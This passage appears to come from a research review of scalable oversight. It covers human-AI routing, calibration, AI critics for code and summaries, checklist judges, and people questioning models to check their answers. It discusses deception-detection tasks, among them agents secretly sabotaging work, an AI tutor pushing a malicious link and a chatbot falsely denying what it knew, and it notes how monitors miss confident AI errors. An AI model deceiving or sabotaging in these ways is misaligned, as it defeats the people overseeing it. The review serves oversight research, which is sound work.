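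When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, judges who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% on the chatbot-reply task. Each task has two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. These items were misleading to begin with, but judges may also have been able to tell from the rationales which answer the AI favoured. In one conversation, a chatbot denied having any information about a user's gender just after giving an answer that assumed the user was male. Sonnet flatly called the denial truthful in its rationale for "not deceptive", but began its rationale for the correct verdict with "one could argue". All three unassisted judges recognised the deception, but only one of the three who saw the list did.

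The subtasks were meant to give people the uncertain parts, but they left the judges little to do. On the questions about local customs, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank, so most judges were reviewing completed answers. One item asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and it had already chosen the wrong reply for both. All three assisted judges followed it, whereas all three unassisted judges had chosen correctly.

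Subtasks could also mislead judges even when the AI knew the answer. For a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's final verdict was right, but the three judges saw only the intermediate questions. Each judge started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong name.

The comparison between conditions is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. The groups may therefore have differed in ability or effort. Some were also very small. Eleven people gave all the unassisted verdicts on the 640 household-robot items, about 175 verdicts each. Still, a weaker group of judges would probably do worse on every kind of item. A large fall in accuracy where the AI was wrong, together with a rise where it was right, looks more like judges following the AI.

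Another limit is that neither assistant could search the web, although the AI judges could on the two factual datasets. The candidate list lowered accuracy on the search questions by 26.3 points, perhaps largely because the AI wrote it without looking anything up. The study also cannot show which form of assistance is better, because Sonnet produced one and Gemini the other.

Mistakes in handling the data nearly reversed some of the results. Because of older ratings, each search question had about seven verdicts without assistance and three with it, which favoured the unassisted condition because larger committees vote more accurately. On the customs questions, a program had discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. The researchers found and corrected both problems. They also found that one transcript, on which judges had supposedly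 over-relied on an AI verdict of "suspicious", did contain the data leak the AI had described. The reference answer appears to have recorded whether the sabotage succeeded, not whether the agent had behaved suspiciously.

### Calibration without discrimination

If assistance makes judges more like the AI, a developer could leave them unassisted and rely on routing. Shi and colleagues tried several routing rules on the verdicts they had collected. One picks the verdict with the higher confidence score, another is the single-threshold rule from the fact-checking study, and a third uses both confidence scores to estimate how likely each source is to be right. They fitted any adjustable settings on one set of items and tested them on another.

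Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of humans with an AI judge, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Even this figure favours routing, because for each combination it uses the rule that did best on the test items. Routing looks slightly better when the datasets are pooled. With unassisted judges and Sonnet, the rule that picks the more confident source was right on 67.9% of the 3,163 test items, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Perfect routing would have reached 79.1%, so the rule gained about one of the twelve points available.

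A router needs the AI judge's confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property called discrimination. Calibration requires only that confidence match accuracy on average, so an AI judge can be calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help the router tell right answers from wrong ones.

Take two invented AI judges, each right on 70 of 100 items:

| | Stated confidence | Items | Right answers |
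|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| Judge B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Judge B | 50% | 50 | 25 |

Both AI judges are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that human judges are right on 60% of any group of items. Judge A's confidence gives no reason to send the humans one item rather than another, and sending them every item would lower the number of correct judgements from 70 to 60. With judge B, a router can send the humans the 50 low-confidence items, of which they get 30 right where the AI got 25. This raises the total to 75.

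The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Judge A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and judge B scores about 0.74. Recalibrating judge A cannot help, because it changes the confidence values without separating the right answers from the wrong ones.

In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, so Sonnet discriminated about as well as the invented judge B. Routing still gained little, partly because real judges aren't 60% accurate on every kind of item, and items that make an AI uncertain may be hard for people too. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a customs question agreed, the humans were right in 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet, and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles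 where Sonnet was similarly inconsistent, the humans were right in 11 and Sonnet in 17. Low confidence shows that the AI may be wrong, but good routing also depends on whether a person would do better.

Confident errors are even harder to route. Asking the same model five times exposes only its random error. If the model misreads a situation the same way every time, it gives five identical wrong answers and appears certain. On unsafe household-robot tasks, the router passed over 39 correct human verdicts because Sonnet's answers were unanimous. Routing was right on only 79.3% of the test items in that dataset, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet alone and 84.7% for unassisted judges alone, so the developer would have done better to use only the human judges.

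Calibration figures can also hide differences between tasks. After rescaling, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 to 0.09 across all datasets combined, but 0.14 to 0.18 within individual datasets. An AI judge that is overconfident on one task and underconfident on another can look well calibrated across the two together. A developer who routes items from a single task would face the larger error.

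### A larger gap between people and AI

Xu and colleagues had already encountered the same problem in a study published in May 2026, in which people were much further behind the AI. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual questions, long reading passages and deception detection. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times. Each item also received three to five unassisted answers from the 420 judges in the baseline. The researchers left one source out of the routing tests because the AI was right on 98.3% of its items. They fitted the routing rules on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952.

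The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the judges' majority vote on 49.9%. The best rules for routing items between them reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or four items, better than the AI alone. The study's estimated statistical power to detect an effect of this size was 5.4%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate of a standard test, so the result is compatible with routing having gained nothing.

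Humans were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Given the two accuracies, the AI must have been right and humans wrong on roughly 28%. Sending the right items to humans could therefore have raised accuracy over the AI alone by at most about nine percentage points, but sending items at random would have replaced correct AI verdicts with wrong ones about three times as often as it corrected errors. The fitted rules so kept the AI's verdict on almost every item.

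The AI's confidence was least informative on the deception items, the tasks closest to oversight. The best confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.81 over the whole benchmark. On the 306 deception items, the researchers tried 39 ways of computing or recalibrating confidence, and all scored about 0.50, which is chance level. In one of the three deception datasets, which contains transcripts of agents that may be secretly sabotaging their work, the AI was right on only 59.4% of items while its confidence stayed high.

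Their version of subtask assistance also failed on deception. Judges using it got none of the 17 low-confidence deception items right by majority vote. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the item into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues later required their assistant to explain how each subtask related to the question under review, so that the subtasks would not leave it out. It is unclear how much Xu and colleagues' judges relied on the AI's answers, because their paper describes an interface that displayed those answers but elsewhere reports that judges did not see them.

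The method did better on questions that break into separate lookups. On the search questions with the lowest confidence, the majority was right on 55% with subtasks and 45% without, but there were only 20 of these questions.

### Why fact-checking may be different

On the sentences that the Google DeepMind fact-checking study routed to people, the human majority vote beat the AI by almost 11 points. On the 122 test items with the lowest confidence in Xu and colleagues' study, the unassisted majority scored 35.2% and the AI scored 37.7%. Low-confidence items were hard in both studies, but people were clearly better than the AI at them only in fact-checking.

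The small gains in the later studies also came mostly from factual questions. Three of the four extra correct judgements in Xu and colleagues' study were on search questions, where routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. In Shi and colleagues' study, routing between unassisted judges and Sonnet gave a statistically clear gain on just two datasets, the search questions (4.6 points) and the questions about local customs (1.5 points).

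One possible explanation is that a person with a search engine can add information. If an AI's answers vary because it has found too little evidence, its low confidence identifies an item where a good search might help. In a deception task, the AI and the judge usually have the same transcript, and the AI's error is more likely to be a misreading that it repeats each time. This is conjecture, since no experiment has varied these conditions while holding the rest constant. Shi and colleagues also do not know how many of their judges used the web.

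The studies differ in other ways that could matter. Both later studies tested their thresholds on new items, but the fact-checking study did not. Shi and colleagues fitted each threshold on several datasets at once, so it may not have suited any of them well. That can't be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues fitted thresholds separately for each dataset or group of related datasets and still gained little.

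On tasks where confidence is a poor guide, a router might use the item's content instead. Xu and colleagues found signs that this could work. In conversations with a hidden agenda, people caught attempts to talk a user into giving away a researcher's email address, while the AI caught suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote such patterns into instructions for another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and chose the human or the AI. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored about one point below the AI alone, which was not a statistically significant difference. On one deception dataset it beat the AI but scored below the humans alone, and on the customs questions it scored almost seven points below the AI.

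On the three safety datasets, which cover unsafe actions and deception, about 59% of the useful human corrections were missed by both content-based routing and routing by agreement among the AI's answers. On the other five datasets, the figure was only 3 to 4%.

### What other human–AI experiments found

Outside AI oversight, too, human–AI combinations often do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. Human–AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An experiment that compared assisted people only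 with unassisted people would therefore often report a success even though the AI alone would have done better.

The results depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Where humans were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a human lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments in the review, the interface and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

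Xu and colleagues' judges were 19 points behind the AI, so on this pattern one would expect a loss from giving them the final say. Routing avoided that loss by leaving 93% to 99% of the items to the AI, so hardly any human judgement entered the final verdicts. A developer who doesn't fully trust the AI judge, perhaps because it shares blind spots with the system under review, may want more human involvement than a rule fitted for average accuracy would allow.

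The meta-analysis provides little evidence on routing. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, the AI assisted a person, who made the final decision after receiving its input. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to humans and AI in advance. Their average effect compared with the better of the human or AI alone was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

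More recent experiments have not changed the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or AI was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. Combinations compared more favourably with the better of the two in experiments where humans and AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031). That analysis was exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways that explain the advantage. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents' errors in classifying experiments could also have affected the result.

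## AI critiques, flagged errors and checklists

A critic is an AI model that describes possible flaws in an output, usually next to the relevant words or lines. The judge checks each one before reaching a verdict. The candidate answers and pre-filled subtasks in Shi and colleagues' study steered judges towards the AI's answer. A critique instead gives judges something narrower to check, and confirming that a particular line of code contains a particular bug is generally easier than searching a whole program for bugs.

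Developers can train a critic to imitate critiques that people have written. They can also use RLHF, with people rating the critic's own critiques. But a rater who can't find a bug can't tell that the critic missed it. Developers can get around this by planting bugs themselves and telling the raters what they are.

### Flaws found and flaws invented

Suppose a program contains ten real flaws, and a critic reports eight of them along with six that don't exist. Its recall, the share of real flaws it finds, is 8/10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 8/14, or 57%.

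The judge now has 14 reports to check. At five minutes each, this takes 70 minutes, including 30 spent on flaws that don't exist. The judge will also make mistakes. If they accept two of the invented flaws and dismiss one of the real ones, the final review lists seven real flaws and two false ones. The critic missed two more real flaws, which the judge will find only by reading the rest of the program.

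A stricter critic might report five real flaws and one invented one. Its precision would be 83%, but it would miss half the flaws. The better choice depends on what each kind of error costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for the value of showing a report to a programmer:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

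If catching a real flaw saves 60 minutes of later repairs, checking a report takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a report from the first critic saves an average of 0.57 × 60 − 5 − 0.43 × 10, or about 25 minutes. If catching a typo saves only 5 minutes, a comment about it saves no time overall, even if it is certain to be right, because checking it takes just as long.

In monitoring, a missed flaw can do far more harm. If catching a dangerous action saved the equivalent of 10,000 minutes, a report would be worth checking even if only one in 600 were right. But a person who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms may not read the next report carefully, so each false alarm probably does more harm as the number grows. The formula also omits flaws the critic doesn't report and the possibility that a judge stops looking at the end of the critic's list.

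### Early critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a single model both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The model learned both tasks by imitating human examples. The researchers then asked judges to list every flaw they could find in a summary. In half of the tasks, judges also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People had written some of the summaries to mislead, and each of these had a hidden flaw that the researchers knew about.

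Judges found about 50% more flaws with the critiques than without. They found the hidden flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% unaided, and took little extra time. Because they might simply have been accepting the model's suggestions, the writers of the misleading summaries checked the judges' lists of flaws. The writers considered 71% of the flaws on the assisted lists valid, and 73% of those on the unaided lists. A developer would use judges' ratings for training, and the critiques lowered the average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale.

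Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were points the summary had left out. The experiment also provides little evidence about flaws the critic didn't mention. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones with their ability to name the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two was smaller in larger models. A model may therefore be able to detect a problem that never appears in its critiques. Using the same model as writer and critic may be another weakness. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses AI critics to label data, got better results when a different model did the criticising, perhaps because models tend to favour their own outputs.

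McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code called CriticGPT, based on GPT-4. The training had four main steps:

1. Paid programmers insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT has written, and describe each bug. They check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same programmers rate several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention.
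3. The researchers use these ratings to train the critic with RLHF.
4. When the critic is in use, a search program generates 28 possible critiques and picks one by its reward score plus a bonus for each comment.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The developer can therefore choose a balance between recall and precision without retraining the critic.

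In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT flagged this error, but it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which the task did not rule out.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on real ChatGPT errors that a person had already caught. Raters compared critiques by CriticGPT alone, by programmers alone, and by programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the unaided programmers 62.8% of the time, and the assisted programmers' critiques to those of the unaided programmers 60.4% of the time. By this measure, adding a programmer to CriticGPT brought no visible improvement.

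Programmers assisted by CriticGPT covered the serious problems about as fully as CriticGPT alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and seldom added their own. The programmers were contractors who normally rated ChatGPT's code and had a median of five years' experience in Python. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could do better than the critic.

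CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first judge had rated "flawless". When it reported a flaw in one of these answers, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. A second judge working without critiques did so for only 6% of answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged as flawed. The study also had no ground truth, so some of the lower ratings could have been mistakes caused by the critique.

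McAleese and colleagues tested judges against ground truth in a smaller experiment. Programmers saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that the critic, an early version without the search step, was too weak. They had sampled ChatGPT many times to obtain the solutions but gave the critic only one attempt at each. But the positive results concern how many flaws people list and which critiques they prefer, while judges in RLHF usually choose between answers. McAleese and colleagues assume that finding more flaws leads to better training data, and acknowledge that critics could instead give all judges the same new bias.

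### Critics in code review

Some later research leaves out the human judge. *DeepCritic* (2025), for instance, presents critics mainly as a way to automate supervision and help models improve their own outputs. The clearest measurements of how critics affect people come from software engineering, where programmers routinely review each other's code changes.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 flaws in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews unaided, a third starting from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third starting from a review that identified every planted flaw. The researchers had written those complete reviews themselves but presented them as automatic.

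| | Unaided | ChatGPT review | Review with every planted flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report about four more issues each, but they reported no more of the planted flaws, which independent developers rated as the most severe. Most of the extra issues were minor, such as a lack of comments in code that was already easy to follow. ChatGPT missed a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

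ChatGPT's own reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, so developers who began with them added very little. If ChatGPT and an unaided developer missed flaws independently, combining their lists would have covered about 71%. They probably tend to miss the same flaws, which would make the real figure lower, but there was clearly room to do better than 50%. The line counts suggest that developers who started with a list missed flaws because they concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while unaided developers looked in more varied places. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing the AI review only after people have submitted their own, though they did not test this.

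The study was small. It estimated that ChatGPT had almost no effect on developers' odds of finding a planted flaw, but the margin of error ranges from halving those odds to doubling them. The version of ChatGPT used was also a much weaker critic than those of 2026. Better critics would not necessarily save time, however. Even with the complete review, developers took about as long as they did unaided, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

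Evidence from companies mostly concerns what programmers do with AI comments and whether they like them. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an AI review shown at the start with one that developers could ask for. Developers mostly preferred to see the review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is a poor guide to which display works better, since participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment preferred the displays that led them into more errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes in which developers acted on many AI comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and took longer on average to finish with each change.

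By December 2025, OpenAI was using a critic to review every proposed change to its own code. Unlike CriticGPT, this critic can read the rest of the project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues tuned it for precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because engineers tend to bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. For critics that score code during training, they recommend favouring recall over precision, since no person has to read those reports.

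Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. Trębacz and colleagues also say that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but give no figures. Neither result compares engineers' accuracy with and without the critic. An engineer may act on a wrong comment or ignore a right one, and bug fixes could have become rarer for other reasons. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may rely too much on the critic and treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

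### Reviewing only what the AI flags

The cheapest way to use a critic is to have people look at its reports and nothing else. In the example with ten real flaws, a perfect judge working this way would remove all six false reports and raise precision from 57% to 100%. Recall would stay at 80%, and a less than perfect judge would lower it:

recall after review = critic's recall × share of its correct reports that the judge keeps

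The two flaws that the critic missed cannot enter the final list, however good the judge is.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) chose this design for a dataset on AI judges. They had AI agents handle customer-service requests and data-analysis tasks, and had AI judges flag errors in individual steps. Three data scientists then reviewed the flags in context. A full review of one agent's record can take hours, whereas checking the flags took 20 to 30 minutes. Pisupati and colleagues say they put precision ahead of recall because reviewing records without flags would have meant redoing the AI judges' whole job.

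| AI judge | Flags | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 68 | 32 |
| All | 1,131 | 555 | 289 | 287 |

About a quarter of the flags were false alarms. Another quarter were in the right place but had a bad explanation, which could mislead a judge about what to correct. With more reasoning effort, the same model made more correct flags and far fewer false ones. The trade-off between recall and precision therefore applies to a given critic, and a better critic can improve both.

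The AI judges reviewed the same records, so the dataset also allows a comparison of their relative recall. GPT-OSS at high effort made 250 fully correct flags, finding about 70% more errors than Qwen3. Its actual recall is unknown because the total number of errors is unknown. It would be 83% if the records contained 300 errors and 25% if they contained 1,000.

The recall test for OpenAI's code critic has a similar problem. Trębacz and colleagues used only flaws that an earlier critic had reported and people had confirmed, so the test did not measure whether the new critic caught flaws that the earlier one missed.

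To estimate how many errors the AI misses, a developer can have people fully review a random sample of unflagged items. If they check 100 of 2,000 unflagged steps and find errors in 3, the AI probably missed around 60 errors, though with only three cases the true number could easily be 20 or 150. A sample of this size would most likely contain no examples of dangerous actions that occur once in many thousands of steps.

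*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates chatbots that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An AI judge and a human reviewer each assess every sampled conversation without seeing the other's verdict, so the system avoids relying on flags. The verdict stands if they agree. Otherwise, a second, usually stronger reviewer sees both verdicts and the AI's reasoning, and decides.

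The table shows how well each method identified conversations in which the chatbot completed the customer's task, measured against audited labels.

| | AI judge alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot: accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| First chatbot: precision | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |
| First chatbot: recall | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Second chatbot: accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% | 81.7% |
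| Second chatbot: precision | 55.8% | 56.1% | 67.6% |
| Second chatbot: recall | 68.6% | 51.4% | 71.4% |

The combined process was between six and seven points more accurate than the better of the two alone, a much larger gain than Shi and colleagues or Xu and colleagues got from routing. But the results are observational and have no confidence intervals. A second reviewer also judged the disputed conversations, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from the AI. It would be fairer to compare the combined process with two people whose disagreements go to a third. Conversations that the AI and the first reviewer both misjudge also skip the second review, so their shared errors go uncorrected here too.

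### Writing the criteria first

People can also contribute before the AI judges anything, by writing the criteria it will apply. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that experts decide what a good answer should contain, while an AI judge only checks which answers contain it. Dietz argues for this because reviewers who see the AI's verdict first tend to approve it, and because unaided reviewers who must give a long answer a single score get tired, miss details and become inconsistent in their standards.

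The method uses "nuggets", single pieces of information that an answer should include or avoid. Researchers have evaluated search systems with nuggets for about two decades, but matching them to answers by hand was slow. In Dietz's prototype, an expert reads anonymous answers in random order and highlights passages or writes notes. For a question about avocados, the expert might highlight a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and note that the fruit's popularity has led to more crime. An AI model rewrites the note as a question that it can check against every answer. The expert can edit the wording, and labels the nugget "must have", "should have" or "avoid". Before saving the nugget, they can see which answers the AI would match to it, with quotes. At the end, they inspect the resulting ranking of the systems and can adjust the weights.

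In this design, the AI doesn't give people a verdict to approve, and anyone who disagrees with a score can trace it to a particular nugget. These features might make evaluations more accurate, but Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't report measuring whether it does.

It also might not always help. If the experts forget a criterion, the AI judge will overlook it in every answer, so the omission becomes a systematic error. Experts who draw their criteria from AI answers may miss anything that all the answers left out. The final step could also hide a mistake, since an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right may just be reproducing their first impression. Some flaws, such as a bug peculiar to one program, are hard to specify in advance.

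A checklist may work poorly as a whole even if each check works well. Suppose an answer fails if it fails any of ten checks, and each check wrongly fails a good answer 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, about 40% of good answers will fail. Luo and Gao's system also uses separate yes-or-no checks, which fixed rules combine into a verdict. Its AI judges had been in use for more than a year, and each part looked acceptable, when an audit first compared their combined verdicts with carefully reviewed human labels. The judges did no better than chance at detecting failures caused by the chatbot's own shortcomings. They flagged a slightly smaller share of these failures than of the other conversations. By the last audit, the share of these failures they flagged was 55 percentage points larger than the share of other conversations. Meta had revised the guidelines, the AI judges and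 the training of reviewers in the meantime, so it is unclear from these figures which change was responsible.

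## Questioning the model and hearing both sides

Critiques and checklists direct judges to points that someone or something else has chosen. A judge who can talk to the AI can follow up on their own doubts by asking it to define a term, defend a step or answer the same question again. Conversation is also easy to provide, since people already use chatbots this way.

### Talking to the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a simple form of sandwiching in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge and others tested understanding of a long text. People who could talk to the model did better than people working alone and better than the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

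Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that part of this gain had a simpler cause. Judges may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a judge knows the answers to 20 of them, no easier or harder for the model than the others. The judge gets those 20 right and copies the model on the other 80, of which 56 are right. The total is 76, which beats the model and the judge, although the judge has not assessed a single argument. In general,

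gain over the model = share of questions the judge knows × share of those the model gets wrong

If the model were right on 95 questions, the same judge would gain only one point. The advantage would therefore shrink as models improved, which is when judges would need it most.

To test this explanation, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On factual questions, participants who reached the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination exposed the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to lead to the right answer more often.

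This evidence is indirect. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, so the same pattern could appear even if every extra message helped. Recchia and colleagues claim only that judges' own knowledge "likely contributed". On the reading questions, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy, and this explanation does not account for the gains.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

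For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each four questions with two possible answers. The AI, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually right, but not on which questions.

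Each participant first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone could question the AI freely before giving a final probability, and they spent about seven minutes on a typical question. The instructions included techniques from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, such as clearing the conversation and asking again, because the AI tended to stick to its mistakes.

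| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Participants after the conversation | 71% |
| – without the opposing arguments | 69% |
| – with the opposing arguments | 73% |
| AI asked directly | 75% |

Talking to the AI made people much more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Their accuracy was 71%, compared with 75% for the AI, a statistically significant difference. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy implies that they must have given up a right answer, or remained undecided, on about 100 of the 576 it got right.

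Participants were worse at catching errors than even the 72 successes suggest. In 20 of them, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation after getting the question wrong earlier. In another 12, participants learned nothing useful, meant to choose the other answer, already knew the answer or broke the rules. In the other 40, about a fifth of the AI's errors, participants drew out a contradiction or worked out the right answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against an AI that deceived competently or was mistaken but consistent.

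A judge who knows nothing about the subject can maximise accuracy by always accepting the answers of a model that is right three times out of four. Disagreeing raises accuracy only if the judge is right more than half the time when they disagree. But a judge who always agrees adds nothing to the oversight signal, so average accuracy can overstate how useful a judge is. Developers who trained on such verdicts would reward the model for every answer it gave, including the wrong ones.

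Participants deferred less to the AI when they saw the opposing arguments. A participant who started at 50% would typically have raised their probability that the AI's answer was correct to about 83% without the arguments and 74% with them. Participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that test in advance. Si and colleagues had found a similar effect with two opposing explanations, but two opposing traces made no measurable difference in the Google DeepMind fact-checking study. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, partly because only a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong.

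Participants without the arguments scored better on calibration. They mostly agreed with the AI, and their confidence was usually justified because the AI was usually right. A developer who chose a procedure by its calibration score alone would have picked the one that encouraged more deference to the AI.

The experiment also tested a financial incentive for good questioning. Half of the participants knew that they would earn £6 if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate when it imitated their way of questioning on new problems. Knowing about the bonus made no significant difference, and nobody earned it. One participant came close, raising the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. This person held unusually long conversations, which may simply have given the AI more steps in which to correct itself.

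### Research after seeing the AI's answer

Participants in the first experiment could not look anything up. For the second, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, gave each 48 questions over several weeks and paid $17.50 per question. The topics were the same, except that the Lojban questions were now about translation. Participants gave a first probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave a second probability, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final one. The AI's answers were again right 75% of the time, and participants again knew that most of them were right.

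Half of the participants also received research questions from GPT-4, ranked by priority, to help them check its answer. For example, when GPT-4 translated "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, it suggested looking up the words for "cry" and "scream", which distinguished the two possible translations.

| | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer, then research | 106, shared between these two groups | 74% | 4 points |
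| AI answer and research questions, then research | | 73% | 6 points |
| Research without any AI answer | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

The research questions did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those who received them did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who could earn $15 for every correct answer and had slightly different instructions. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI's questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so participants who followed them may have wasted time.

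Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong and even when they could earn a bonus for being right. The odds they gave its answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong, so research did help them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. An AI answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may take this as support for the conclusion.

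The experiment doesn't isolate that bias, because ordinary search results could also have misled people who had never seen the AI's answer. The only comparison is with ten people who worked without the AI's answers, and the researchers did not assign them at random. They scored about the same on average as everyone else. However, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

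Scores varied little in the group with the AI's answer and no research questions, which suggests that people tended to get the same questions right and wrong. If everyone had an independent 75% chance of getting each question right, scores on 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the actual figure was 4. Showing everyone the same AI answer had probably raised ρ in the error formula.

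Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the AI's answer until the judge has finished might not stop the judge from favouring it. A judge asked to verify a powerful model's claim that it is safe already knows what the model claims. Even without being told, a judge who expects the model to be competent may guess its answer and favour it.

### How debate is supposed to help

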